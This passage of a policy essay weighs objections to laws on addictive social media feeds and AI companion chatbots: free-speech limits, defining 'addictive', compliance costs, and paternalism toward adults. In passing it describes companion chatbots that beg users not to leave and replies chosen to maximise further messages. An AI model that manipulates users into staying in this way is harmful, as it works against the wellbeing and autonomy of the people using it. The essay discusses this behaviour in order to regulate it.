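Free speech is the most serious legal objection in the United States. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs present editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. According to the article, this severely weakens Section 230, the law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It also argues that the lawsuits are really about content, because infinite scroll would harm nobody if there were nothing interesting to scroll through.

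Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits such laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that choosing and ordering posts under a platform's own content rules is protected expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are protected too. The following year a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalized feeds for minors, but blocked the part about like counts because it considered that part a regulation of content. The Meta settlement removes like counts without raising that question, because the company agreed to it. In a case against Character.AI, a judge said in 2025 that she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties settled before she had to decide.

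A rule about training might be easier to defend in court than a ban on particular words. It could forbid a company from selecting replies by their predicted chance of getting another message, while still allowing its chatbot to say "don't go" if that reply was selected for another reason. But a court could still see the choice of training goal as an editorial decision.

Critics also object that nobody can define "addictive" precisely enough for a law. California's law on minors' feeds largely avoids the problem by defining an addictive feed as one that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions. This definition is fairly clear, but it covers a feed of excellent chemistry lessons as well as one that scatters good clips among dull ones. A definition based on compulsive use would fit the concern better, but regulators would need the kind of evidence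 researchers still dispute.

Vague or overlapping duties can also favor large companies. *SB 1119*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a later chatbot bill, records trade groups' objections that the bill was too prescriptive and overlapped with SB 243. One group warned of disproportionate costs for startups. These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but a small company might find an annual audit much harder to afford than OpenAI would.

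The objection about paternalism is stronger for adults than for children. The man who paid $40 for a companion that helped him talk about autism had judged its value for himself, and a regulator who made all companions cold would be overruling him. Banning companions from pleading with users to stay would take much less from him, since he could still use his whenever he wanted. Some adults may want a character who begs them to stay, just as some people want sad films. A law could keep the pleading off by default and let adults explicitly ask for it.

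Time limits for adults could work in a similar way. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people chose their own limits, and any change took effect the next day. Under this rule, someone could still spend four hours a day with an AI companion, but she would have to choose that limit the day before, when the companion wasn't prompting her to stay.
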